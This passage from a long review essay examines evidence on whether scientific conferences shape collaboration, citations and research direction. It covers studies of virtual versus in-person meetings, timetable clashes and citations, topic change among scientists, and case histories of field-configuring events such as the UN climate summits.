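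Assigned groups can have a larger effect at virtual meetings even if those meetings do not produce more collaboration overall. People at an in-person meeting can find a partner over dinner, so their teams follow the official schedule less closely. Online, two participants may talk only in their assigned group. Richard Wiener, who led the creation of Scialog, gives much the same explanation. The organisers tried an online "happy hour", but fewer people wanted to come after a day of video calls.

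Virtual meetings did worse in other ways. They were about half as effective at building a community, and 80 per cent of their participants submitted a proposal, compared with 88 per cent in person. A well-organised video meeting seems to work nearly as well as meeting in person for getting strangers to write a proposal together, but not for building a field whose members know one another.

The study also includes more than 250,000 pairs from three very large meetings of the American Physical Society. RCSA reports that the small Scialog meetings were much better at starting collaborations. This is to be expected, because Scialog funds new teams and the physics meetings do not. Measuring collaborations per pair also favours small meetings, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than attendance.

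Daniel Abrams, who led the university side of this research, goes further in Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025), saying there is strong evidence that scientific conferences build community and spark new ideas and collaborations. The schedules support the claim about collaborations at Scialog, at least for the choice of partner, but they don't test whether the meetings sparked new ideas.

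*Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022) examines ideas more directly, through laboratory experiments and field studies at an engineering firm with teams in five countries. People produced fewer creative ideas by video than in person, apparently because focusing on the screen narrowed their thinking, but they were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue. This fits the Scialog results reasonably well, since picking a partner from an assigned group is closer to choosing an idea than to inventing one. It also means that a count of proposals could miss a loss in originality.

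*Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* (Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes, 2023) contrasts two views of how scientists communicate. On one view, they only exchange information, so video calls can easily replace travel. On the other, they also absorb the standards and habits of their field from the people around them, so an online meeting may be a poor substitute even when everyone hears the same talks. Such a loss would be slow to show up in joint proposals and papers.

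In the survey reported in *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects*, 58 per cent of respondents said the pandemic had damaged their ability to find collaborators, while 20 per cent said it had improved it. The survey can't separate the effect of cancelled conferences from that of closed laboratories and the pandemic's other disruptions.

Organisers of a 2024 microbial ecology meeting compromised between in-person and online formats by linking local gatherings online. According to *MEEhubs2024*, people who took part virtually reported fewer formal scientific discussions and less recognition than those who went to a local hub. Some felt like second-class participants. But people chose how to attend, and those who stayed at home may have had less time for the conference. Some people at the hubs made few new contacts because they already knew many of the others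 there.

The broadest evidence on remote work comes from *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.6 million preprints. The share of collaborations that were between institutions had been falling since 2015 but rose after 2021, and co-authors' institutions became farther apart. First-year citations fell for preprints on subjects other than COVID-19. Venturini and colleagues conclude that digital tools widened scientists' networks but could not replace the creativity of meeting in person.

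Their data can't support that conclusion, because they cover science before and after 2020 but include no group that kept meeting normally. Citations to a new preprint also depend on how many other papers appear and how scientists choose what to cite. In their model, distance became a greater obstacle to collaboration until 2021, then a smaller one until the end of 2023, as conferences and other travel resumed. The rise in distant collaboration could therefore be due as much to the return of meetings as to their absence.

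## Citations: which ideas attendees take up

Conference attendees spend much of their time listening to talks. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked whether listening makes any difference when the audience could read the same papers online. They used data from Confer, an application that let people browse a conference programme, mark the papers that interested them and get a personal timetable. They followed about 2,500 users at 25 in-person computer science conferences between 2013 and 2020 and tracked what those users later cited.

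The study covers 83,726 pairings of a user with a paper they marked, so a paper counts once for each user who marked it. It also covers 108,402 pairings of a user with a paper they did not mark that was in the same session as one they did.

### Two talks in the same slot

People mark papers that are relevant to their work, so they would cite these papers more than others even if they heard none of the talks. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore use clashes in each person's timetable to compare marked papers with one another.

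Suppose a user marks two talks that start at 10:00 in different rooms and only one at 11:00. She can see the 11:00 talk but only one of the 10:00 talks. Nobody recorded which room she chose, so each 10:00 talk counts as half an opportunity to see a presentation, and the 11:00 talk counts as a full one. If she had marked four talks for 10:00, each would count as a quarter. If seeing a talk makes people more likely to cite the paper, users should cite the papers they marked less often when they marked other talks for the same time.

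The regression is:

Y = τ/(C + 1) + P + U + ε

Y is 1 if the user cites the paper within a given period and 0 otherwise. C is the number of other talks the user marked in the same slot, and τ (tau) is the effect of a full opportunity to see the talk. P and U are amounts specific to the paper and the user, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. Because of P, the comparison is between users who marked the same paper, some with a clash and some without, so it does not matter if organisers give the best papers the best slots. U accounts for some people citing far more than others.

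For unmarked papers, C is the average number of clashes among the marked papers in the same session. If a user marked two of a session's four papers, one with one clash and the other with three, the average is two, so each unmarked paper counts as a third of a full opportunity.

### Planned and unplanned citations

Having a full opportunity to see the talk raised an attendee's chance of citing a marked paper within two years by 1.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 2.4 per cent. For unmarked papers in the same session, the increase was 0.5 points. The table shows how these effects change over time, with standard errors in brackets.

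| Years since the conference | Marked, baseline | Marked, effect of talk | Unmarked, baseline | Unmarked, effect of talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | +1.3 (0.3) | 0.3% | +0.3 (0.1) |
| 2 | 2.4% | +1.5 (0.3) | 0.4% | +0.5 (0.1) |
| 5 | 3.7% | +2.4 (0.4) | 0.9% | +0.9 (0.2) |
| 7 | 4.3% | +2.4 (0.6) | 1.4% | +0.8 (0.3) |
| 9 | 5.3% | +1.2 (1.1) | 1.5% | +0.8 (0.5) |

The gap shows no sign of closing in the first seven years, so talks seem to do more than prompt people to cite a paper sooner. The nine-year figures are much less certain because only the 2013 conferences are old enough to be included.

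Most of the two-year effect on marked papers appeared within the first year. Citations that come so quickly probably often go into projects that were under way before the conference, so they are weak evidence that the talk inspired new work.

The baseline is the model's prediction for someone with no chance of seeing the talk. This is an extrapolation, because users had four or more clashes in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, so nearly everyone had at least a one-in-four chance of seeing any given talk. The data give more direct evidence on the difference between no clash and one clash, which the model estimates at 0.75 points for a marked paper.

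Teplitskiy and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect was unplanned. For every marked pairing, they divided 1.5 percentage points by the number of marked talks in the slot, then added up the results to get about 935 extra citing pairs. The same calculation for unmarked papers, using 0.5 points, gave about 410. The unplanned share is therefore 410 of 1,345, or 30.5 per cent.

That total is roughly one extra cited paper for every two users. It is also a share of the citations that talks caused, not of everything the users cited. By the same estimates, talks account for about a third of all citations to marked papers within two years and nearly half of those to unmarked ones.

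The 30.5 per cent figure is imprecise, since the standard errors of the two effects imply a range of roughly 20 to 40 per cent. In their 2023 article about an earlier version of the study, Teplitskiy and colleagues put the share at 22 per cent and the increase for marked papers at about 50 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent in the 2024 revision.

It also assumes that every unmarked paper was unplanned. Someone might mark one talk as a reminder to attend a session and intend to hear all four, so some of the "unplanned" citations may have been planned. Teplitskiy and colleagues call their estimate conservative because it leaves out corridor conversations and sessions where the user marked nothing, but this assumption could make it too high.

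### Close to what listeners already do

To see which ideas spread, Teplitskiy and colleagues measured the *semantic distance* between each presented paper and the user's own work. They used a language model to convert each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which describes a direction. Papers on similar subjects have similar directions. The distance between two papers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is zero when they point the same way. The researchers averaged this distance over everything the user had published in the previous five years.

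The next table divides the pairings into quarters by distance. For each quarter, it shows how many percentage points a full opportunity to see the talk changed the probability of citation within two years.

| Distance from the user's work | Marked papers | Unmarked papers | Unmarked, adjusted for distance of marked papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter | +2.7 (0.7) | +1.9 (0.4) | +2.4 (0.4) |
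| Second quarter | +1.8 (0.6) | +0.5 (0.2) | +0.8 (0.2) |
| Third quarter | +0.4 (0.5) | +0.2 (0.2) | +0.5 (0.2) |
| Most distant quarter | +1.0 (0.5) | −0.1 (0.2) | +0.1 (0.2) |

Among unmarked papers, nearly all the unplanned citations went to work very close to the listener's own, and the quarter of talks furthest from that work had no detectable effect.

The pattern is less clear for marked papers. The effect in the most distant quarter is larger than in the third, though it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The gap between the closest and most distant quarters is only about two standard errors. People also rarely cite distant papers, so an extra percentage point could be a large relative increase. Talks may therefore still spread distant ideas to people who have chosen to hear them.

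Perhaps the effect falls with distance because people skip distant talks. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this by assuming that users choose sessions for the marked papers, then adjusting for how distant those papers were. The last column of the table shows that the effect on unmarked papers still falls with distance, which suggests that attendance is not the whole explanation. But marked and unmarked papers in the same session tend to be about equally distant from the user, which left little independent variation. To get usable estimates, they had to drop the adjustments for individual papers and users that make the main results credible.

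They conclude that distant ideas are harder to absorb. A simpler possibility is that listeners understood the talk but had no reason to cite it in a paper about something else.

The measure of distance also has problems. Someone who writes half their papers on accessibility and half on data visualisation will be fairly far, on average, from a talk on either. The distance is also missing for 13 per cent of pairings, partly because some users had no earlier papers. Yet the published results by quarter list as many observations as the main analysis, so it is unclear how these pairings were treated.

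Even with these doubts, the finding suggests that talks mainly spread work close to what the audience already does, much as sharing a room at Harvard produced extra grant applications only among people from the same clinical area. This is still useful. A talk of about fifteen minutes made researchers considerably more likely to use work close to their own, even though such work should be easy to find, particularly when it is online. Keeping up with one's own specialty seems to be harder than it looks. But citing more of this work doesn't necessarily mean that attendees have changed topics, and finding out whether they do requires different evidence.

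Teplitskiy and colleagues go further and say that events designed to promote interdisciplinary work are likely to have very limited effect. Their data can't show this, because even the most distant quarter of papers came from computer science conferences that the user had chosen to follow, usually in the user's own field. The researchers also cite earlier work in which scientists identified distant ideas as particularly influential on their research, so counting citations might understate the importance of the distant ones.

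### Were the clashes accidental?

The design assumes that clashes are unrelated to how much a user wants to cite a particular paper. Users could break this assumption by removing clashing talks from their timetables. If the talk someone most wants to see clashes with two others, she might unmark those two. Her favourite would then have no recorded clash, and she would probably have cited it anyway, so the estimated effect would be too large.

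Two checks address this. Adding controls for semantic distance and for whether the user and presenter share an institution left the estimates at 1.5 and 0.5 points. This is reassuring because both controls strongly predict citation, though neither would identify the one talk somebody came to hear. Teplitskiy and colleagues then removed every pairing without a clash, since tidying would create those. The effects rose to 4.3 points for marked papers and 1.8 for unmarked ones.

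Teplitskiy and colleagues take this as support for their method, and it does count against the idea that tidying produced the whole result. But the estimate nearly triples when half the data is removed, so it is not very stable. They suggest the increase arises because younger scholars mark more papers, have more clashes and learn more from talks. Another explanation is that the formula is wrong about how clashes work. The larger estimate implies that going from one rival to two lowers the chance of citation by about 0.7 percentage points, whereas the main estimate implies 0.25. A person who marks three talks for the same slot may also be less interested in each of them, and would then cite them less regardless of which talks they missed.

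Conference organisers could also have affected the clashes. Zhang, Bhardwaj and Karger, who presented the Confer tool, report that organisers used its data to help plan schedules. *Attendee-Sourcing* describes how this began at CHI 2014, a human-computer interaction conference with more than 3,000 attendees. People could mark papers on Confer for 45 days before the organisers announced the programme, and the organisers could use these preferences to decide which talks to schedule at different times.

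If organizers gave different time slots to papers that the same people tended to mark, a user's remaining clashes would more often involve papers outside their main interests. People probably cite such papers less whether or not they see the talks, which would again make talks look more effective than they are. Adjusting for each paper and each user does not solve this, because the bias depends on how well a paper suits a particular user.

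The early marking also has an advantage, because people could not avoid clashes before the schedule existed. A good test of whether tidying matters would be to repeat the analysis with only the marks made before the schedule came out and left unchanged.

### Whose citations, and what they mean

Most of the data come from two human-computer interaction conferences, CHI and CSCW (computer-supported cooperative work), so the findings reflect that field more than the total of 25 conferences suggests. The users were also a minority of attendees who chose to plan their time with an application. People who plan carefully might learn more from the talks they select, or depend less on talks because they have already browsed the papers.

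The result is more impressive in one respect because the papers were available online. Users who missed a talk could still read the paper, so the estimate measures what the talk added to online access. The papers were also final versions, so comments from the audience could not have improved them. When De Leon and McQuillin studied the citations lost in 2012, they could not fully separate the effect of improving papers from the effect of making them better known. Of these two effects, only the second could explain the result here.

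The baseline probably also includes benefits of being at the conference, such as meeting an author over coffee after missing the talk. The study therefore measures what talks add for people who are there. It can't show how much they would have cited if they had stayed at home, or whether citations to papers they heard about replaced citations to other papers.

A citation is also weak evidence of influence. More than half of citations reflect little or no intellectual influence on the people citing, according to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022). Its survey asked nearly 10,000 authors about specific papers they had cited (LSE, 2022). Citations to papers that were already highly cited were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence. Few conference papers are highly cited within two years, so many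 of the extra citations may be passing mentions. But citations prompted by a talk might reflect more influence than those prompted by an online search, because the listener has spent fifteen minutes on the argument. Nobody has asked Confer's users how much the papers they cited influenced them.

### Ideas that arrive uninvited

There seems to be no replication at other conferences, and Confer has since closed. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the closest independent test, studied about 551,000 emailed invitations to review manuscripts for a medical journal. It compared invitees who clicked to decline, and so had probably seen the title and abstract, with those who never replied. The two groups had cited the manuscripts' corresponding authors at almost identical rates beforehand. Afterwards, those who clicked cited them 12 to 14 per cent more, or about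 one extra citation a year for every 500 invitations.

People who never reply may be about to leave research or have changed jobs and email addresses, and their citations would then fall for reasons unrelated to the invitation. But those who clicked to decline also cited the author in a larger *share* of their later papers, which is harder to explain that way.

As a further check, Wang and colleagues used the fact that people respond less to invitations sent at weekends. This gives an effect 12 to 14 times as large, which would mean that glancing at an abstract more than doubles a person's citations to its author. That is hard to believe, although they consider it the more credible estimate. Editors working at weekends may send different manuscripts or write to different people. The smaller figure is still decent evidence that a brief, unsought encounter with an idea can lead to citations.

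Some people may be much more receptive to unfamiliar ideas than others. In *Serendipity in Science*, Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) studied how citations changed after new cataloguing rules led North American university libraries to reshelve some journals, mostly in the 1980s. The *Journal of the American Medical Association*, for instance, moved from A to J, so its readers walked past different journals. After the moves, scientists whom the researchers classed as more open cited more unfamiliar and recent work, while those with deep experience in one area relied more on familiar and older work.

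The move also made familiar journals harder to find, so it tested more than chance exposure. Nahm and colleagues think this difficulty is why experienced scientists fell back on what they had already read. But if openness varies this much, a few listeners could be taking up ideas from distant, unmarked talks even though the average effect is close to zero.

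## Research direction: do scientists change topics after a meeting?

The strongest studies of conferences measured co-authorship or citations, not changes of topic. A few examined topics, but the study of direct flights measured them for whole firms, the Harvard experiment compared rooms at a single event, and Chai and Freeman compared Gordon attendees only with one another. No study seems to have tracked individual scientists' topics before and after a conference and compared them with those of similar scientists who did not attend.

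### Measuring a change of direction

To measure a change of direction, an analyst sorts a scientist's papers into topics and compares the mix before and after an event. Subject codes are the simplest method but can be crude. Web of Science, for instance, assigns subject categories to whole journals, so a biologist who takes up a new question but keeps publishing in the same journal appears not to have changed topic. Keywords allow finer distinctions. Analysts can also group papers by the words in their abstracts, which Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, considers a more direct sign of the knowledge a scientist is using. The number of groups is always somewhat arbitrary, and if the groups are broad enough, hardly anyone will seem to change topic.

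The choice of measure matters as much. An ecologist might have published ten papers on bird migration in the three years before a workshop on light pollution. The table shows three possibilities for the ten papers she publishes in the three years after it.

| After the workshop, the ecologist | Cites a workshop paper | Topics published on | Share on light pollution | Cosine similarity to earlier mix |
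|---|---|---|---|---|
| cites a talk in a paper on birds | Yes | 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| adds a side project | Yes | 2 | 10% | 0.99 |
| moves the main programme | Yes | 2 | 70% | 0.39 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two mixes of topics are identical and 0 when they share no topics. In the last row it is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.7²), or 0.39.

Citations don't distinguish these three outcomes. Topic counts make the side project look the same as the wholesale move, and cosine similarity barely changes with the side project. The share of papers on light pollution is the easiest figure to interpret, but someone has to decide which papers to include, and a study of how street lamps affect migrating birds is arguably about both subjects.

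A scientist can also take up a new topic without giving up an old one. Gautheron draws on the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who observed that scientists usually work on several problems at once and change gradually, by adding a problem, replacing one with another, or neglecting one. If a workshop leads people to add a problem and work longer hours, research on the new topic grows without reducing research on others, but if they replace a problem, research on the old one falls.

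Joint papers also make topic changes hard to measure, because they change the record of every author, including one who only contributed a familiar technique. A change of venue can also be mistaken for a change of topic, since a new conference could fill up with papers on its theme even if nobody had changed what they work on. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) examines why researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, have moved to other conferences. It separates how much of the shift is due to authors changing topics from how much is due to the field publishing the same topics elsewhere. It also compares each author's mix of topics before and after the move, which should differ more for authors who moved because their topics changed.

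### Before and after a training institute

The closest thing to a direct test is *Mapping the mHealth Nexus* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which studied an institute funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The institute trains about 30 scholars a year in mobile health, the use of devices such as phones and wearable sensors in medicine. It combines webinars, team projects and time together in person, so it requires much more of participants than an ordinary conference does.

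Ren and colleagues collected 16,580 publications by 176 scholars who attended the institute between 2015 and 2022. They used a language model to place the papers on a two-dimensional map, where papers with similar titles and abstracts lie close together. For each scholar, they found the average position of the papers from the three years before the institute and the three years after. Of the 163 scholars with papers in both periods, 104 (63.8 per cent) moved towards areas where mobile health papers were denser.

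Most scholars stayed near their original discipline and shifted towards the nearest cluster of mobile health work, though a few moved a long way. The share of scholars' papers on mobile health also rose, substantially in engineering, medicine and psychology.

Ren and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the result by simulating scholars moving in random directions. The simulations almost never produced a figure as high as 63.8 per cent. But scientists don't choose topics at random, and people who sign up for an institute on mobile health are probably already moving towards that subject. Mobile health may also have been attracting researchers generally in those years. It would be better to compare participants with applicants the institute turned away.

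The map could produce some of the movement. Mobile health papers lie mostly near its centre. If a scholar's few earlier papers fell near the edge by chance, their later papers would tend to be closer to the centre even if their interests hadn't changed, and the comparison with random movements doesn't account for this. The headline figure also counts a tiny shift the same as a large one. The study shows that many participants' work moved closer to the institute's subject, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how many would have moved anyway.

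### Working groups and other meetings

*Impacts of an Interdisciplinary Research Center on Participant Publication and Collaboration Activities* (Bishop, 2013) examined repeated small meetings at an American centre for mathematical biology. The centre's working groups typically have 10 to 12 members and meet two to four times over two years, for three to five days each time. Bishop compared 46 faculty members' publications from 2007–2008 with their publications from 2010–2011.

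Joining a group was associated with 40 per cent more co-authors, but no change in the number of papers a person published or the number of subject categories they published in. This suggests that the groups changed collaboration but not research direction.

The mix of categories did change, which can happen even when the number of categories stays the same. Ecology fell from 45 to 39 per cent of participants' articles, while mathematical and computational biology rose from 5 to 9 per cent. Bishop's abstract reports this as a shift towards mathematical fields. However, the rise in mathematical and computational biology is only about ten articles, some of which may be the groups' own joint papers. The study had no comparison group, and Bishop lists adding one as a task for future research.

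Other evaluations provide weaker evidence of a change in research direction. *Assessing research network and disciplinary engagement changes induced by an NSF program* compares researchers before and after they received grants from the US National Science Foundation to build networks. Afterwards, their papers had more authors and institutions and showed signs of being more interdisciplinary. But the articles citing those papers were about as diverse as those citing a control group's work.

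*The collaborative effect of scientific meetings*, a study of an annual symposium on milk genomics, reports that 64 per cent of the attendees it analysed had more collaborators after their first visit. It covers only the 311 of 606 attendees who published on milk or lactation. Because it leaves out attendees who never took up the subject, it can't show how often attendance leads to a change of topic.

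Organisers can also ask participants whether a meeting changed their work. In *Assessing the effectiveness of the one paleopathology workshop*, 27 of 32 respondents said a year later that the workshop had led them to form new research collaborations. Participants may well be a better source than keyword counts on what prompted a project. But they can only guess what they would have done without the workshop, and a new collaboration on ancient disease is not much of a change in research direction for someone who already studies it.

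### The price of a small change

There is better evidence on how hard it is to get scientists to change topics by other means. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health offered funding for research on topics the agency chose. Their responses show how much funding it takes to draw them away from their usual work.

Changing a scientist's research direction takes a lot of money. According to the abstract of Myers's 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a shift of one standard deviation requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies initial funding of roughly $330,000 a year. Myers describes a shift of this size as "qualitatively small". ACSH, an American advocacy group, gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a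 different virus but keeps the same research animal and approach.

The exact amount of funding needed is doubtful. ACSH also mentions awards about 65 per cent larger, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase, and the published abstract says only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding". The importance of similarity is clearer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to a call affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile, and funding mattered much less.

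Myers measured applications, so the results show what scientists were willing to attempt, and some applicants may have changed their research little. The calls also seem to have attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost to the funder.

A grant increases the money available for working on a topic, while a good conference talk may convince scientists that the topic is more promising than they thought. Myers's estimate therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of persuasion. But a persuaded scientist still has to learn new methods and perhaps find new equipment and staff, and a conference doesn't fund any of that.

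### Does changing topic pay?

Scientists may also have good reason to keep to their topics. Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found that research has less impact the further it lies from the researcher's earlier work, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. A referee's report on the study, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises its data but suggests other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. For example, if work in a new area takes longer to win recognition, an early count of citations would exaggerate the penalty. The report also questions the use of journals instead of fields.

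*Become a better you* (Yu, 2021) seems to contradict this. Among more than 14,000 physicists, those who changed direction more were more likely to increase the impact of their work, and their productivity was no different. But the study compares each physicist's later work with their earlier work. People whose first topic was going badly have the most reason to leave it and the most room to improve, even if their new papers do worse than those of established specialists. Physicists who changed topic, failed and left research may also be missing from the data. So both findings could be right, and neither shows what would happen to a scientist who changed topic because of a workshop.

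### How physicists adapted

Gautheron's study follows people who changed direction without anyone paying them to. It covers 2,094 high-energy physicists over a period when particle colliders faced growing competition from astrophysics as a source of new results. Gautheron sorted the vocabulary of their abstracts into 15 research areas and compared each person's mix in 2000–2009 with that in 2015–2019. The change score is:

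c = ½ × Σ|yₖ − xₖ|

Here, xₖ is the share of a physicist's attention given to area k in the first period, yₖ is the share in the second, and Σ means the sum over all areas. A score of 0 means the mix stayed the same, and 1 means the physicist moved entirely to new areas. The invented ecologist would score 0, 0.1 and 0.7 in the three cases.

Half of the physicists scored between 0.21 and 0.40, so a typical member of the group redirected about a third of their attention over more than a decade. Random variation in vocabulary accounts for some of that change. Dark matter's share doubled, mainly because physicists moved to it from neutrinos and from the forces studied at the Large Hadron Collider.

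Physicists tended to move where their existing knowledge was useful. Gautheron estimated how difficult it was to shift attention between each pair of areas, using the mathematics of moving goods between places at the lowest cost. These estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of physicists with expertise in one area who lacked it in the other. The model already allowed for such a link when making the estimates, so the correlation is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it fits what Myers found about funding.

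Physicists with expertise in several areas changed topics most, while senior physicists and those with many collaborators changed less. Physicists whose collaborators knew about a wider range of areas changed slightly more and were more likely to enter a new area. This gives some reason to think that meeting people from other areas could matter, but the study measured ties between established co-authors, which are much stronger than a conversation at a conference. All the factors together explained only 17 per cent of the variation in change scores.

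The shift was also gradual. A 2010 workshop on dark matter would have looked very successful, because many attendees would probably have worked more on the subject in the following years even without it.

### Entry after a leading scientist dies

A subject can also change because new people enter it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how small areas of the life sciences changed after 452 eminent researchers died while still active, comparing them with similar areas whose leading scientists survived.

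Publications by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while those by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 per cent. Five years after the death, the increase had offset the decline. Most of the growth came from researchers in other fields, not from rivals already in the area. These newcomers worked on the area's central questions but drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

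The knowledge needed to enter these areas presumably did not become easier to acquire when a star scientist died, so something else had been keeping outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used control of funding or journals to keep them out, and think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Outsiders entered less where the star's close collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication.

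This complicates the argument about the effort of learning a new field. If outsiders stay away because they expect a poor reception, a meeting that welcomes them might bring in people who could already do the work. A meeting dominated by the field's leading figures could keep them away. Both possibilities are speculative, because Azoulay and colleagues didn't study meetings, and losing a field's leader is a far bigger change than holding a workshop.

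### Who might still move

If even large grants shift established scientists only slightly, a short meeting is unlikely to change the average attendee's topics much. The evidence from the Paris laboratories also suggests this, since the effect of being neighbours seems to have depended on continuing contact.

A small average change can reflect large changes by a few people. If a workshop led five of its 100 attendees to redirect an extra half of their work, the average change score would rise by 0.025. If scores vary as much as they did among Gautheron's physicists, a comparison with 100 similar people would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the study would probably not detect the change. But five more researchers could matter a great deal to a subject that previously had ten.

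Scientists who already work close to the meeting's subject can most easily switch to it, since they may need little more than a new dataset or a colleague's advice. But they are also the people most likely to have switched without the meeting, so their later papers are weak evidence that it had any effect.

Gautheron's study provides little evidence about newcomers, because it included only physicists with at least five papers in each period, and the median physicist in the sample had been in research for 23 years by 2015. A doctoral student choosing a first topic has no laboratory to convert and little reputation to lose, so it is more plausible that meetings have a large effect on students, though the evidence for this is indirect.

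Some of that evidence comes from faculty job offers. *Gender and the influence of research environment in topic selection* (2024) compares early-career scientists who accepted a faculty position with others who declined one. Those who accepted were more likely to move towards the department's topics, even when the analysis left out papers they wrote with colleagues there. People may accept an offer partly because they already plan to work on those topics. But the comparison accounts for topics that were becoming popular everywhere, which the study of the mobile health institute did not.

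A meeting where departments recruit or funders look for applicants could therefore change research direction far more through jobs and grants than through its talks. Only the jobs and grants that scientists would not have found anyway would count as effects of the meeting.

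## Histories of conferences credited with founding or redirecting a field

Sociologists of organisations write histories of particular conferences, reconstructing what happened and what people did as a result. They call a meeting a *field-configuring event* if it helps settle what a field is called, who belongs to it, which standards it uses and what it works on. These histories are the main evidence that conferences can change a field's research agenda.

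### What makes an event field-configuring

*Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (Lampel and Meyer, 2008) lists six features of such events. People from different professions, organisations and places gather in one location, usually for a few hours or days. They have time to talk informally, and they take part in some ceremony. They exchange information and try to make sense of it together, and they leave with contacts and reputations they can use elsewhere.

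Almost any conference has these six features, including the political scientists' annual meeting, so having them doesn't show that a meeting shaped its field. Schüßler, Grabher and Müller-Seitz (2015), in *Field-configuring events*, acknowledge a common criticism that the concept lacks focus and therefore explains little. They also note that researchers have favoured prominent events such as the Olympic Games and the Grammy awards.

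Lampel and Meyer's distinction between strong and weak mandates is more useful. An event has a strong mandate if the important people in a field give it formal authority, or if it has a near monopoly on legitimacy. An event with a weak mandate mainly helps people meet, and they then influence the field in small groups. Most scientific workshops have weak mandates, and their influence is harder to trace because they produce no collective decision.

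The evidence includes programmes, attendance lists, sponsors, recorded talks, interviews and the researcher's own observations. One study that Lampel and Meyer describe analysed the verbatim transcript of a congress of Jewish lawyers in 1944, four years before the founding of Israel. The lawyers arrived with different ideas about the future state's legal system, and the transcript shows how those ideas related to one another. But to show that the congress influenced the courts, a historian would also need records from later years.

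Historians can detect changes in a field's agenda that a comparison of attendees with non-attendees would miss. If a funder opens a new grant programme because of a meeting, non-attendees can apply too, and subtracting their change from the attendees' change removes the effect the analyst is looking for. A historian can look for the funder's reasons in minutes and letters.

### A dispute over ear implants

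*Conferences as Venues for the Configuration of Emerging Organizational Fields* (Garud, 2008) describes three conferences that Garud attended while companies were developing cochlear implants and bringing them to market. These implants help deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve with electricity.

Specialists disagreed over whether cochlear implants should have one electrode or several. They argued bitterly at a 1985 meeting of ear, nose and throat doctors and again at a 1987 meeting of speech and hearing specialists. Lampel and Meyer report that, in Garud's account, a later consensus conference held by the US National Institutes of Health resolved the dispute.

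Garud's great advantage was that he was there before anyone knew which side would win. People who recall such an argument twenty years later tend to remember the winning side as obviously right, or to believe they were on it.

The study gives less reason to think that implants would have developed differently without the conferences. Doctors were also learning from their patients which devices worked better, and they might have settled on devices with several electrodes anyway. The consensus conference may only have made that choice official, or brought it forward by a year or two. Monthly counts of each device surgeons implanted would help distinguish these possibilities.

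Another case from the same collection more strongly suggests that the conference itself made a difference, because the outcome wasn't the one the organiser had planned. From 1998 Rob Stuart, a fellow at the Rockefeller Family Fund, held planning meetings to win large foundations' support for a national strategy on technology for non-profit organisations. These led to a three-day conference at Kykuit, New York, where Stuart meant to launch the strategy. The foundation officers who came backed a rival organisation, Npower, instead. They might still have made up their minds before they arrived, and only their earlier letters or notes could settle that.

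Neil Gross and Crystal Fleming apply a similar approach to philosophy in a chapter on academic conferences and the making of philosophical knowledge. They treat a conference as part of how philosophers produce an argument, not just a place to announce one. Meetings could plausibly affect research direction this way, since a philosopher needs no laboratory to take up a new question, and an invitation with a theme and a deadline may be enough to determine which paper they write next. Drafts from before and after the meeting could show what changed in response to the audience's objections. But such a history covers one person's work, and it would take many of them to show that a conference had changed the direction of philosophy as a whole.

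### Climate summits that stopped producing change

Most of these studies concern meetings that seem to have worked. *Moving Deckchairs Around the Titanic* (Schüßler, Rüling and Wittneben, 2013) makes this point and examines the annual United Nations climate conferences, which mostly did not work. The 1997 conference in Kyoto produced a treaty that committed industrialised countries to binding emissions cuts. The 2009 conference in Copenhagen was supposed to prepare a successor treaty but failed.

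Schüßler and colleagues had unusually good data. They conducted 28 interviews at two meetings in 2008 and 2009, held 11 more with experts afterwards, and observed 13 major climate policy events. They also coded all 204 issues of a daily negotiation bulletin that covered the annual conferences from 1995 to 2011.

They found that the conferences grew more complicated after the Kyoto treaty came into force in 2005. More people came, with more varied interests, and the issues multiplied until nobody could follow all of them. Delegates spent more of their effort coordinating within their own groups.

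The technical meetings before Copenhagen had not brought countries' positions closer together. In response, the organisers called the conference a summit, the UN Secretary-General asked the advertising industry to help publicise it, and heads of state held a separate round of preparatory meetings. As a result, the political talks became disconnected from the technical ones, rumours spread of a parallel negotiation, and so many people came that the logistics broke down.

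An observer at the 2008 conference in Poznań was glad that people thought it less important than Copenhagen, because everyone was more relaxed and more open to new issues. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that people may first consider a topic at one meeting and decide on it at another.

Schüßler and colleagues conclude that the conferences had come to maintain the field instead of changing it. *On melting summits* (2014) reports that many participants found the meetings useful for their own purposes, but that what they did there had little connection with the institutions at the centre of climate policy. High attendance and a busy programme can therefore be poor signs of a conference's influence. *Durban as a case in point* (Schüßler, 2011) adds that the groups most in need of change had begun to look for other forums.

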